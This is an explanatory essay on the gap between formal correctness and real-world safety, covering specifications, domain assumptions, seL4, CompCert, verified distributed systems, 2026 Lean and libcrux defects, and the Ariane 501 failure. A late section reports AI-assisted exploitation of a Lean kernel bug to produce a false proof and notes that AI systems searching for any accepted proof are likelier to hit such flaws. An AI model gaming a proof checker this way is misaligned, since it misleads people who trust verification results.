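# Why formally verified systems can still be dangerous

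## What "correct" and "safe" mean

Formal verification is mathematical proof, usually with a computer checking every step, that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Engineers use it where a software mistake could cost lives or a great deal of money. They use it in railway signalling and aircraft control, and in the operating systems and compilers on which other programs rely. A proof can cover every possible state of a system, while testing can reach almost none of the states of a very complex one. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has worked on software in dangerous systems since about 1980, quotes an estimate that TCAS, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, has 10^40 possible states.

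Calling a program "correct" means only that it meets its specification. Safety concerns what happens to people and property when the program is controlling something. A verified system can therefore still injure people, because its specification may call for a harmful action, the physical world may differ from the mathematical model in the proof, or a fault may damage memory or hardware while the program runs.

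### A proof about three lines

Here is a fragment of software for an imaginary drug pump:

```
dose := weight * rate
if dose > limit then
    dose := limit
```

The fragment's specification has two parts. The precondition, which must be true before the fragment runs, is that weight, rate and limit are all zero or more. The postcondition, which must be true when it stops, is that dose is at least zero and at most limit.

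The first line multiplies two non-negative numbers, so dose is non-negative. If dose exceeds limit, the third line sets it to limit, which the precondition requires to be non-negative. Otherwise, the third line does not run, and dose is already between zero and limit. The postcondition therefore holds in both cases, for every patient and every drug.

Robert Floyd published this way of reasoning in 1967, and Tony Hoare recast it two years later in the form that became standard (Lamport, 2024, *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*). The property is called partial correctness, which means that if the precondition is true at the start, the program can stop only in a state where the postcondition is true. Termination, the claim that the program does stop, needs a separate proof.

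The proof does not guarantee that the pump gives the right dose. If a nurse enters the weight in pounds when the rate is per kilogram, the dose will be 2.2 times too high unless the limit prevents it, and the proof will still hold. A one-line program that always sets the dose to zero also meets the specification. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, adopts Jaffe's test for this weakness: a specification is complete if it is enough to distinguish the desired behaviour from that of any undesired program someone might write. The pump's specification falls well short of this because it allows even a program that never treats anyone.

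A proof applies to a model, a mathematical description of the real system, and the model can be inaccurate. The argument above used ordinary arithmetic, in which numbers can be any size. Many small processors store a number in 16 bits, which can hold only values from −32,768 to 32,767. On such a processor, 300 times 200 typically comes out as −5,536 instead of 60,000. That is below any limit, so the third line does not run, and the pump receives a negative dose from a program with a valid proof. Serious verification tools address this by including 16-bit arithmetic in the model, but their proofs still apply to a model rather than to the device itself.

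### "Safety" as logicians use it

Much software never stops, so a postcondition is of little use for it. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport needed something more general for programs with several processes running at once. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides what must be proved into two kinds of property. A safety property is a statement that something will not happen, and a liveness property is a statement that something must happen. Partial correctness is a safety property (the program will not stop with a wrong answer), and termination is a liveness property.

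Lamport's example is a buffer with room for *b* messages. A producer puts messages in and a consumer takes them out. The producer waits only when the buffer is full, and the consumer only when it is empty. If *n* is the number of messages in the buffer, the safety property is that 0 ≤ *n* ≤ *b* at every moment. To prove it, Lamport attaches a condition to each point in each process and checks that the conditions hold at the start and that every step preserves them. Because there are two processes, he must also check that neither process can make false a condition the other relies on. A condition that is true in every state the program can reach is called an invariant, and most safety proofs consist of finding the right one.

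Lamport himself made the definition of safety exact in 1984. A year later Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, did the same for liveness, and they restated safety in a slightly different form, which is the one given here. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A set P is a safety property if every execution σ that lies outside P goes irreparably wrong at some identifiable point:

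σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an *i* such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P

where σᵢ is the first *i* states of σ. They also proved that every property whatever is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, so the division leaves nothing out.

Under this definition, the bad thing need not hurt anyone. In one of Alpern and Schneider's examples, first-come-first-served, the bad thing is serving a request out of turn. A system can also satisfy many safety properties by doing nothing. A ventilator that never moves satisfies most of them, but its patient dies. Hillel Wayne remarks in his newsletter Computer Things that an idle system satisfies every safety property, which is slightly too strong. "The valve opens within two seconds of the alarm" is a safety property, because nothing can repair the breach once two seconds have passed, and an idle system violates it. So when a supplier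 reports a proof of "safety", the question to ask is which bad event the proof rules out.

### "Safety" as engineers use it

Engineers define safety in terms of losses. Leveson defines an accident as an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss, which can be death, injury, property damage, pollution or a failed mission. Safety is freedom from accidents. A hazard is a system state that will lead to an accident when combined with some worst-case set of surrounding conditions.

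The definition of a hazard is deliberately narrow, so that it covers states the system should never be in and that a designer can work to prevent, such as two aeroplanes flying closer together than the minimum separation. If it covered anything that could possibly end in an accident, an aeroplane in the air would be a hazard, and the designer of an air traffic control system could eliminate it only by grounding the fleet. Whether a hazard leads to an accident depends on the surroundings. A release of toxic gas, for example, harms people only if there are people nearby.

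Reliability is a separate quality, the probability that a system does what its requirements say over a stated time and under stated conditions. A gas heater that lights every time but leaks carbon monoxide into the bedroom is reliable and unsafe. If a heater has an oversensitive flame sensor that shuts off the gas every other morning, it is unreliable but still safe, as long as the cold harms no one. Improving one quality can even worsen the other. In Leveson's example, a stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse.

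Correctness is a kind of reliability. A program that always meets its specification is a perfectly reliable component, but not necessarily a safe one. In her Communications of the ACM column, Leveson goes further and argues that software on its own is neither safe nor unsafe, because it releases bits rather than energy. She compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places and the trigger is pulled the same way, so the difference in danger comes from the surroundings.

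### Linking the program to the world

In papers between 1992 and 1997, the software engineering researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out a way to connect the specification, which describes a program, with the losses, which happen in the world. According to Zave, they had felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood such basic matters better.

Their scheme first sorts statements by what they describe. A requirement, R, is something people want to be true in the world. Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, insists that one can state it without mentioning the computer. A specification, S, may refer only to events and states that the computer shares with its surroundings, such as a switch it can throw or a sensor it can read. There is usually a gap between the two, filled by domain assumptions about how the surroundings behave whatever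 the computer does. Michael Jackson labels these assumptions E, for environment, though W, for world, is also common.

His lift example illustrates the gap. The passenger wants the car to stop level with the floor, but the computer can only switch a motor and read a sensor. The sensor at each floor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor goes off. If the computer cuts the motor when the sensor comes on, the car will stop a quarter of an inch below the floor. Those two measurements are domain assumptions, and whether the passenger can step out safely depends on them as much as on the program.

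The condition for the whole arrangement to work is that R follows from W and S together:

W, S ⊢ R

Michael Jackson insists that this deduction use no other knowledge of the environment. Every fact about the world on which safety depends must therefore be written down in W, where someone can check it.

A hypothetical dough mixer in a bakery has a guard door. A small computer reads a sensor on the door, controls the bolt that locks it, and turns the motor on and off.

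- **R:** nobody can touch the blade while it is turning.
- **S:** switch the motor on only when the door sensor reads "closed" and the bolt is home; keep the bolt home until ten seconds after the motor goes off.
- **W:** the blade stops within eight seconds of the motor going off; when the sensor reads "closed" and the bolt is home, the door is shut and stays shut until the bolt moves; there is no way to the blade except through the door.

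If the blade is turning, W implies that the motor is on or was turned off less than eight seconds ago. S then implies that the bolt engaged before the motor started and is still engaged. From this, W implies that the door is shut and there is no other way in, so nobody can touch the blade.

### How harm gets through

Each part of the scheme can be wrong while the others are right, and the mixer shows what follows in each case.

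R may omit a harm or allow it. Flour dust can explode, and the mixer's requirement doesn't cover dust, so a spark from the motor could burn down the bakery while R still holds. Or the owner may have asked for a cleaning mode in which the blade turns with the door open, in which case R allows the injury. In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, Daniel Jackson (2009) warns that it is tempting to state the critical property in terms of something near the software, because that is easier. For a radiotherapy machine, he writes, the critical property is that the patient does not receive an excessive dose, not that the code computes the beam settings correctly.

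The specification S may not guarantee the requirement R. If the specifier writes "five seconds" but the blade needs eight to stop, the program can meet S and W can be true, yet a baker can still open the door while the blade is moving. Sometimes no specification can guarantee R. Michael Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request when that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot tell one passenger from another, so no program can meet this requirement until somebody changes the equipment.

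W may be false. If the brake wears or the bakery fits a heavier blade, stopping might take fourteen seconds, even though the program and its proof have not changed. In Daniel Jackson's simplified account of the 1993 Warsaw accident, the assumption that an aircraft on the ground has turning wheels failed on a wet runway. People also change W by adapting to the system. Bakers tired of the ten-second wait may find that a spoon handle keeps the bolt from closing properly. Michael Jackson points out that W has to describe the world as it will be once the system is in use, so part of W is a forecast.

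Finally, the computer may not behave as the verified program specifies. Suppose the mixer counts down its ten seconds from a stored number, which is 1010 in binary. If a stray particle flips the first bit, the number becomes 0010, or two, and the bolt opens six seconds before the blade is sure to have stopped. A compiler that mistranslates the program can cause similar damage even when the hardware works correctly.

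A proof about the program rules out mistakes in carrying out S, such as starting the ten-second count when the motor goes on. It does not establish R, W or the step from S to R. Other proofs can cover more. Once someone has written W, S and R in a formal language, a computer can check the deduction that joins them, which would expose the five-second error. A proof that extends down through the compiler leaves less room for the running code to differ from the verified text. But no proof can establish that W is true of a particular mixer or that R covers everything the bakery would regret, because a proof only compares statements with each other, not with the world. Leveson's column in Communications of the ACM makes the same point, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

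In that column, Leveson says harm involving software practically always comes from causes that a program proof doesn't rule out. She writes that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen in 40 years came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. Her book also cites a study by Lutz of 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors arose most often from gaps between the documented requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system.

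This is good evidence that requirements deserve more attention than they get, but weaker evidence for Leveson's further claim that reducing implementation errors will have little impact on safety. The errors Lutz studied surfaced late in testing, when earlier checks had probably removed many plain coding mistakes, and the same is likely true of most systems that reach an accident report. Some of the disagreement is also about how to classify errors. Michael Jackson attributes the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine to "relatively straightforward programming errors", citing a study that Leveson co-wrote. Leveson traces the flawed logic she finds behind losses to inadequate requirements. If nobody wrote down what the code had to do, both descriptions fit, and a proof would have required writing that down first.

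## What was proved and what was assumed

A supplier who calls a system "formally verified" is claiming only that someone proved something about some part of it. To judge that claim, the buyer needs to know what the proof is about, what property it establishes, how its subject was modelled, what it assumes, and what else must work for the result to be trustworthy.

### Reading the claim

John Regehr, a computer scientist who tests compilers, divides a verification argument in much the same way in his blog post *Who Verifies the Verifiers?* He writes that even if the program has no bugs and people want the right property from it, the model, the formal version of the property and the proof all leave plenty of room for error.

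A proof often covers only part of a product. A proof about the code that compresses a file may not extend to the code that opens it, so it is worth asking which modules and versions the proof covers.

The proved property may be weaker than its name suggests. Regehr's example is a sorting routine whose specification requires the output to be in order but not to contain the same items as the input. A routine that always returns an empty list meets that specification. The word "secure" is even vaguer than "sorted". *When is a Verified Program Secure?*, from the PLSE programming-languages group at the University of Washington, explains that a proof of security holds only for a stated attacker with stated abilities. A program that hides a password from someone across the network may still leak it to malware on the same machine.

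The model may leave out something that matters. Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* contains a proof of binary search, a standard way of finding an item in a sorted list. In 2006 Joshua Bloch noticed that this proof has the same flaw as the drug pump's. It doesn't account for the fact that, on a very long list, the sum of two positions can be too large for the computer's integers.

Assumptions are the statements a proof uses without proving them. They belong to the trusted base, which is everything a proof relies on but does not check. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides the trusted base into formal models of components, such as the processor; components with no model, such as the linker or the operating system; and the tools that check the proof.

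### The assumptions behind seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program on the machine can reach. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code does what its specification says. According to seL4's summary of the proofs, some configurations now also have proofs that the machine code matches the C code, that the kernel keeps programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission, and that the system starts up in the intended arrangement. Other configurations lack some of these proofs, and a few, including the multicore version, are unverified. "We use seL4" therefore doesn't settle which proof applies.

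The developers publish what they take for granted in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct. They handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to hardware.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code have done their job. The proof begins with the kernel already in memory and in a consistent state.
- The hardware works as its documentation describes, nobody has tampered with it, and it is running within its operating conditions.
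- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, including the one that stores address translations, so that they have no effect on its behaviour.
- Memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs. The developers prove conditions that justify this, but they chose the conditions by hand, and the proof checker cannot tell whether they missed one.
- No device other than the processor and its memory-management unit writes to memory directly, or else every such device behaves itself.
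- For the confidentiality proof only, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak. The developers know this to be false, because the model has no timing channels.

These assumptions call for different responses. Someone building a product on seL4 can do little about the assembly code except rely on the developers' review of it, but could break the assumption about devices without changing the kernel. Many network cards and disk controllers write directly to memory, and if a driver gives one of them the wrong address, the device can overwrite the kernel even though the proof is still valid. The seL4 developers say that someone must verify such drivers for the proof to apply. The assumption about timing matters much more for a bank than for a pump, where it may not matter at all.

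The compiler is not on the list because, on some processors, an automatic tool checks the machine code against the C code. On other processors, the compiler is still part of the trusted base. The developers also assume that their logic is consistent and that their proof checker, Isabelle/HOL, checked this proof correctly. They consider these two assumptions much safer than the others.

They argue that assumptions are not a defect, because an exhaustive list reduces what must be trusted from many thousands of lines of code to a few small, specific pieces. Their records support this. In more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the verified configurations: hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and start-up code.

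For the C code, the prover checks that the list of assumptions is complete. As a developer explains in the forum thread *Which code is verified?*, it reads the kernel's entry points and requires either a proof or an explicit assumption for everything they call. If anything is missing, the whole proof fails. Hardware has no comparable check, so that part of the list is only as complete as its writers' knowledge of the machine. Someone must also deal with the assumptions once they are listed. Lawrence Paulson, the original author of Isabelle, remarks in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that every assumption has to be addressed somehow, though not necessarily by formal proof.

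### Smith and the moon

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar was picking up its own signals reflected from the rising moon. The officials who met to assess the threat doubted the report and launched nothing, because the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and Khrushchev was in New York.

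Brian Cantwell Smith, a researcher at Xerox in Palo Alto, told this story in 1985 to a congress of physicians campaigning against nuclear war. In *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), he argues that proving the warning system's program correct would not have prevented the alarm.

Every program works from a model of its subject. A program that doses patients may represent their weight but not their taste in music. The model has to leave out most things, because nobody could compute with all of them. But the program acts in the real world, which includes everything the model leaves out. Engineers write both the specification and the program in terms of the same model, so a proof that the two agree does not show that the model matches the world. If the model omits the moon, for example, the specification and the program omit it too, and the proof still succeeds.

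Smith adds that the specification itself can be wrong. Suppose it requires a program that takes a number C and produces A and B such that A × B = C. Someone writes a program, proves that it meets this specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program answers 1 and 14, and it will always answer 1 and C. The proof is still sound, because the specification doesn't rule out 1. If the specifier now rules out 1, the program may answer −1 and −14.

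He concludes that the word "correctness" is misleading, nearly to the point of being immoral. He argues, as Leveson does, that a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree, and he wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead.

The two examples fail in different ways. In Michael Jackson's terms, the factoring specification S does not guarantee the requirement R, while at Thule the assumption W was false, because an echo of a certain kind did not always mean a missile. Jackson's scheme also suggests a reply that Smith doesn't consider. To prove that the alarm sounds only when missiles are coming, and not just that the program responds properly to certain radar signals, the designers would have needed the premise that only missiles return such signals. They would have had to write that premise down, and an astronomer might have read it and seen that it was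 false. The designers could still have believed the premise and moved on. But Smith's claim that a proof would have given no reason to expect the moon to come up is true of proofs about programs, and less clearly true of proofs about requirements.

There are two other replies to Smith's remark that the program and its specification are "extremely similar". First, a specification is often much shorter, because it doesn't have to include the steps for getting the result. The factoring specification fits on one line, so a careful reader has a fair chance of spotting the missing condition. Second, writing a specification exposes mistakes. Smith himself grants that bugs like the answer 1 × 14 often come to light when people try to construct a proof, because they have to be explicit about their model.

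He reported that the state of the art was verifying programs of several hundred lines. That is now out of date, since seL4 is far longer, but his argument about models doesn't depend on program size.

### Can anyone verify a physical machine?

In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that proofs of programs would never play the part in software engineering that proofs play in mathematics. Mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, use it and argue about it, and nobody would do that for thousands of tedious lines of proof about a payroll program. Real programs also change constantly and have complicated specifications.

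Proof checkers have since taken over the tedious reading. They can check a million steps, and do it again after every change. But they cannot establish whether the specification is the right one, so specifications and lists of assumptions still need the social process that De Millo and his colleagues described.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more radical objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can verify algorithms by deduction because algorithms are logical structures, but that a program running on a computer is a physical cause of physical effects, and knowledge of physical things comes from experience. He concluded that the success of program verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

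A group of researchers in the field replied in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that Fetzer had misrepresented their aims, since verification was never meant to provide an absolute guarantee. Fetzer later protested in an online discussion that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics. Decades later, in *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) offered a short refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. Every program, including one running on real hardware, meets a specification that is logically equivalent to "true", and the proof takes a single step.

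Ladkin's example does refute the claim of impossibility, but its specification rules nothing out. For any useful specification, a proof about a physical machine needs the premise that the machine works as described, and no proof supplies that premise. The seL4 developers acknowledge that if a cosmic ray changes the memory, the predictions of their proof do not apply. The proof shows only that if the hardware behaves like the model, the program will behave like the specification. Fetzer was right that whether the hardware behaves like the model is an empirical question. But the proof still has value, just as a bridge calculation has value even though someone has to test the steel.

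### What testers found in verified software

How much protection the conditional gives is something people can measure, by attacking verified software and noting where it breaks.

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), CompCert's theorem guarantees that the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source, provided that CompCert succeeds in compiling the program and the program never does anything that the C language leaves undefined.

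Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They built a tool, Csmith, that writes random C programs, each with exactly one legal meaning. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the output from one compiler's version differed from the majority, that compiler probably had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tried sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

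The CompCert compiler also had bugs. One version translated a function that should return 1 into code that returned 0. That bug and five similar ones were in the unverified front end, which reads the C code. Another fault was in the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on a number. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the resulting code, so no faulty program got through. Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in the verified middle of the compiler, which rearranges code to run faster, after about six years of processor time. Every other compiler they tested had bugs there. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to part of the front end.

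This is strong evidence, but it has limits. For example, Csmith did not yet generate floating-point arithmetic or recursion, so the result does not cover them. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system for nuclear plants whose developers compile with CompCert and take the sensible precaution of strictly avoiding the extensions that its proof does not cover.

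Results were more mixed for distributed systems, in which several servers hold copies of the same data so that the service survives a crash. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications and by testing the running systems, which included duplicating, dropping and reordering network packets and interrupting writes to disk.

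| System | Code joining verified parts to the network and disk | Specification | Verification tools | Verified protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Eleven of the bugs, a majority, were in the thin layer that connects verified code to the operating system, and nine of those made servers crash or hang. Verdi's servers periodically saved a snapshot of their data, but the code deleted the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost the data. In another case, the failure was in a function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code. The proof did not cover stack memory, and the function ran out of it when a server more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up.

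The IronFleet specification error is the subtlest of the 16. A client that receives no answer sends its request again, and the network itself sometimes delivers a message twice. If the request is to withdraw £100, the server had better carry it out only once. IronFleet's code did discard duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the protection off, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers answered that they had known about the gap. The property they had proved, linearizability, did not in their view include carrying out each request exactly once, and the application could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the source code to make this clear. The dispute over the definition doesn't need settling to see the danger. A buyer who read "linearizable" the way Fonseca and colleagues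 did would have expected protection that the next programmer could delete without any alarm. (Deliberately breaking a program to see whether its proof fails is one of the methods for testing a specification.)

IronFleet's build program did not detect the error message when the theorem prover crashed, so it reported success even for programs containing a plainly false claim. The distribution included mismatched libraries that caused the prover to crash.

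Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified systems' protocols, the difficult rules by which the servers agree, and found none. They counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. They warn against comparing totals, since the unverified systems are much larger, do far more and have many more users to find bugs. Their explanation for the lack of protocol bugs in the verified systems is convincing. A verified component can violate a proved property only if its developers make a mistake in the code and a matching one in the specification or the verifier that happens to hide it, whereas in an unverified system one mistake in the code is enough.

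### Defects reported in 2026

AI agents can now write both a program and its proof, and other agents can search for its flaws. Ten agents produced lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. Lean (2026), the project behind the language, describes the code as proved correct and gives the main theorem, which is four lines long. It states that compressing any data and then decompressing the result returns the original, provided the data is no larger than a limit the caller sets. This theorem alone would also hold for a "compressor" that just copied its input. Lean-zip's other proofs cover steps of the compression format.

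A researcher who blogs as kirancodes had an AI agent attack the library and reports the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Before the test, kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation, which would have shown the agent that the code was verified. The agent ran the program on about 105 million automatically generated inputs in roughly 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code.

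It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime, the code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n*, and if a malicious file sets *n* to 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round to 23. The program then tries to read an enormous amount of data into a 23-byte space. Lean's developers had a fix awaiting approval when kirancodes wrote about the bug. The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which didn't check the size stated in a file, so it ran out of memory and crashed. No theorems covered this part. Kirancodes had at first described everything left after the stripping as verified code, so even someone studying what a proof covers can get it wrong.

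The kernel of Lean's proof checker, the small program that makes the final check on every proof, had a bug that let it accept a proof of a false statement. In July of the same year, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that he had produced with AI assistance and that exploited the bug. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report of the cause. An independent checker did not have the same bug, but according to Lean's release note, Kumar could make it accept a false proof too by exploiting an unrelated fault. More kernel fixes followed in August.

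In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a different flaw in Lean. One of Lean's text functions gave one answer by its logical definition and another when compiled, and anyone could use that contradiction to prove any statement. The kernel was not at fault this time. The false proof used an option that adds the compiler to the trusted base, and Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms shows when that option has been used.

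These cases weaken the seL4 developers' view that the checker is the last thing to worry about, though perhaps not by much for seL4 itself. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges that Isabelle has had such bugs too. Someone honestly trying to prove a true theorem is unlikely to stumble on one. An AI system searching for anything the checker will accept is more likely to find one, so it is worth running its proofs through a second checker and reviewing the axioms they use.

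The libcrux dispute was about whether anyone had run the checker on the faulty code. Cryspen had advertised libcrux, its cryptographic library, as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance". *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), by the consultancy Symbolic Software, quoted those words and reported several vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Cryspen's chief research scientist replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He acknowledged two recent bugs in libcrux and said both were in unverified parts. He stressed that the library was an early release and that its documentation recorded what was proved for each module. So far, he wrote, "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

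Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes three errors in the specification and proofs. The clearest concerns ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key, designed to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers into *d* bits and later expands them. To expand a number, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programmers do this rounding by adding half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing. The specification added 1,664 instead, which is the right figure for compression. With *d* = 4, zero therefore expands to 104 instead of 0. The program rounds correctly. The second error was a formula elsewhere in the specification that left out a step the program performs. The third was a lemma, an intermediate result in a proof, which stated that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit.

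Trying to prove that the program matched its specification would have exposed the two specification errors, as Smith said such attempts do. The program and the specification disagreed, so no sound checker would have accepted the proof. Symbolic Software argues that even a finished proof would only have shown that the program matched the wrong definition, but that cannot be right for these two errors. Nobody saw a proof fail because the build settings made the checker accept the affected modules without checking them. A status file in the repository nevertheless listed those modules as verified for correctness.

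Bhargavan's sentence is still narrowly true, since the running code gave the right answers in all three places. But he also wrote that every change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that checked the module containing the false lemma. People who relied on the status file were therefore relying on a proof that, as far as the repository shows, nobody had run in full.

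Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software later raised the count in *Verification Theatre* (2026), which lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen fixed two of the later findings in March and credited their discoverer. Cryspen also revised its documentation and, in *libcrux 0.0.4*, promised a public security advisory for every release that fixes a bug. For more direct evidence, a buyer can ask for the log of the latest complete proof run, with every axiom and every module that the checker accepted without checking.

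## Accidents in which the software met its specification

The specifications behind software accidents rarely look dangerous. Each contains a rule that makes sense in the situation its writer had in mind but causes harm when the system follows it in a different one. Seeing a few of these rules alongside the accidents they led to makes it easier to recognise others beforehand.

Nobody had formally verified the software in any of the five accidents below, so none of them was caused by a faulty proof. For each accident, we can still ask whether the software could have been proved correct against the specification the engineers actually had. If so, the proof would not have prevented the accident.

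### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, puts the loss at about 370 million US dollars and the delay to the programme at a year. The official account is the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

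The rocket had two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement and had identical hardware and software. One supplied data to the main computer while the other ran alongside it as a backup. An exception is an error that a processor detects while running a program. The specification required a unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, storing a record of it and shutting down its processor.

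Shutting a unit down as soon as it detects a fault suits hardware failures. Parts break at random, so two units seldom fail together, and a healthy backup can take over from the one that stopped. The Board found that people in the Ariane programme habitually planned only for random failures.

The units also ran an alignment function that Ariane 5 did not need after lift-off. Before launch, this function works out which way is down and which way is north. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart the countdown without repeating an alignment that takes 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown, but its engineers kept the function running after lift-off. The Board presumed they did so because they did not want to change software that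 had worked well.

The failure then took a few seconds:

1. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. This drove up a number in the alignment function called the horizontal bias.
2. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the backup unit tried to convert this number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer. The number was too large to fit, the processor raised an exception, and the unit shut down as its specification required.
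3. Less than a tenth of a second later, the active unit did the same for the same reason.
4. As it failed, the active unit sent out diagnostic data. The main computer treated this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces broke it up, and its self-destruct system fired as designed.

On the first Ariane 5 flight, both inertial reference units were healthy, but each stopped its processor when a calculation the flight no longer needed failed. Their rule for exceptions required them to stop, so a proof that they followed the rule would have succeeded. In the inquiry board's view, the decision to stop the processor was ultimately fatal.

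The overflow itself is a less clear case. Tools that prove the absence of run-time errors could not have verified the conversion without an upper limit for the horizontal bias. The engineers had already checked for overflows by hand, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were wrong about the horizontal bias. The Board found no sign that they had used any trajectory data, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

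An engineer using a proof tool could have entered the limit that held for Ariane 4, and the proof would have succeeded. But the limit would have appeared in a list of assumptions, where someone who knew Ariane 5's trajectory might have noticed it. Instead, the assumption was buried in so much documentation that outside reviewers had little chance of finding it.

A test that fed the real units simulated signals for an Ariane 5 flight could also have exposed the problem. The engineers had planned to include the units in simulations of the whole system, but in 1992 they decided to use software stand-ins.

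The Board recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best available data, and ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced that the processors would no longer shut down on detecting a fault. This change was right for Ariane 5 but would be a poor universal rule, because the proper response depends on whether the backup could have the same fault. If one unit has a broken gyroscope and the other is sound, the main computer is better off without the broken unit's data.

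### Le Lann's dissent

The Board blamed "specification and design errors in the software" of the inertial reference system. Gérard Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, accepted its account of the events but rejected this diagnosis. In his view, the programmers had made no mistake. The conversion procedure was correct, but somebody had given it too little room for its result. The maximum horizontal bias depends on the physics of the rocket's trajectory, which programmers are not in a position to decide.

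Le Lann supports this with a thought experiment. If the engineers had built the conversion into a chip, with the same 16 bits for the answer, the flight would have failed in the same way and the Board would have called it a hardware design error. He thinks that label would have been equally meaningless.

Le Lann traces the Ariane 5 failure to three stages of work that come before programming. When the engineers gathered the requirements, they didn't list horizontal velocity as a quantity the computers shared with the outside world, or record that alignment should end at lift-off. When they designed the system, they relied on two identical units without showing that no single fault could disable both. They also made the unwritten assumption that a failed unit would send nothing, so they had no defence when one sent diagnostic data. When they fixed sizes and quantities, they allowed 16 bits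 for a number that needed more. Le Lann wanted engineers to prove, before anyone wrote software, that the modules would together solve the client's problem if each met its own specification. This is close to Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave's demand that the requirement follow from the specification and the domain assumptions.

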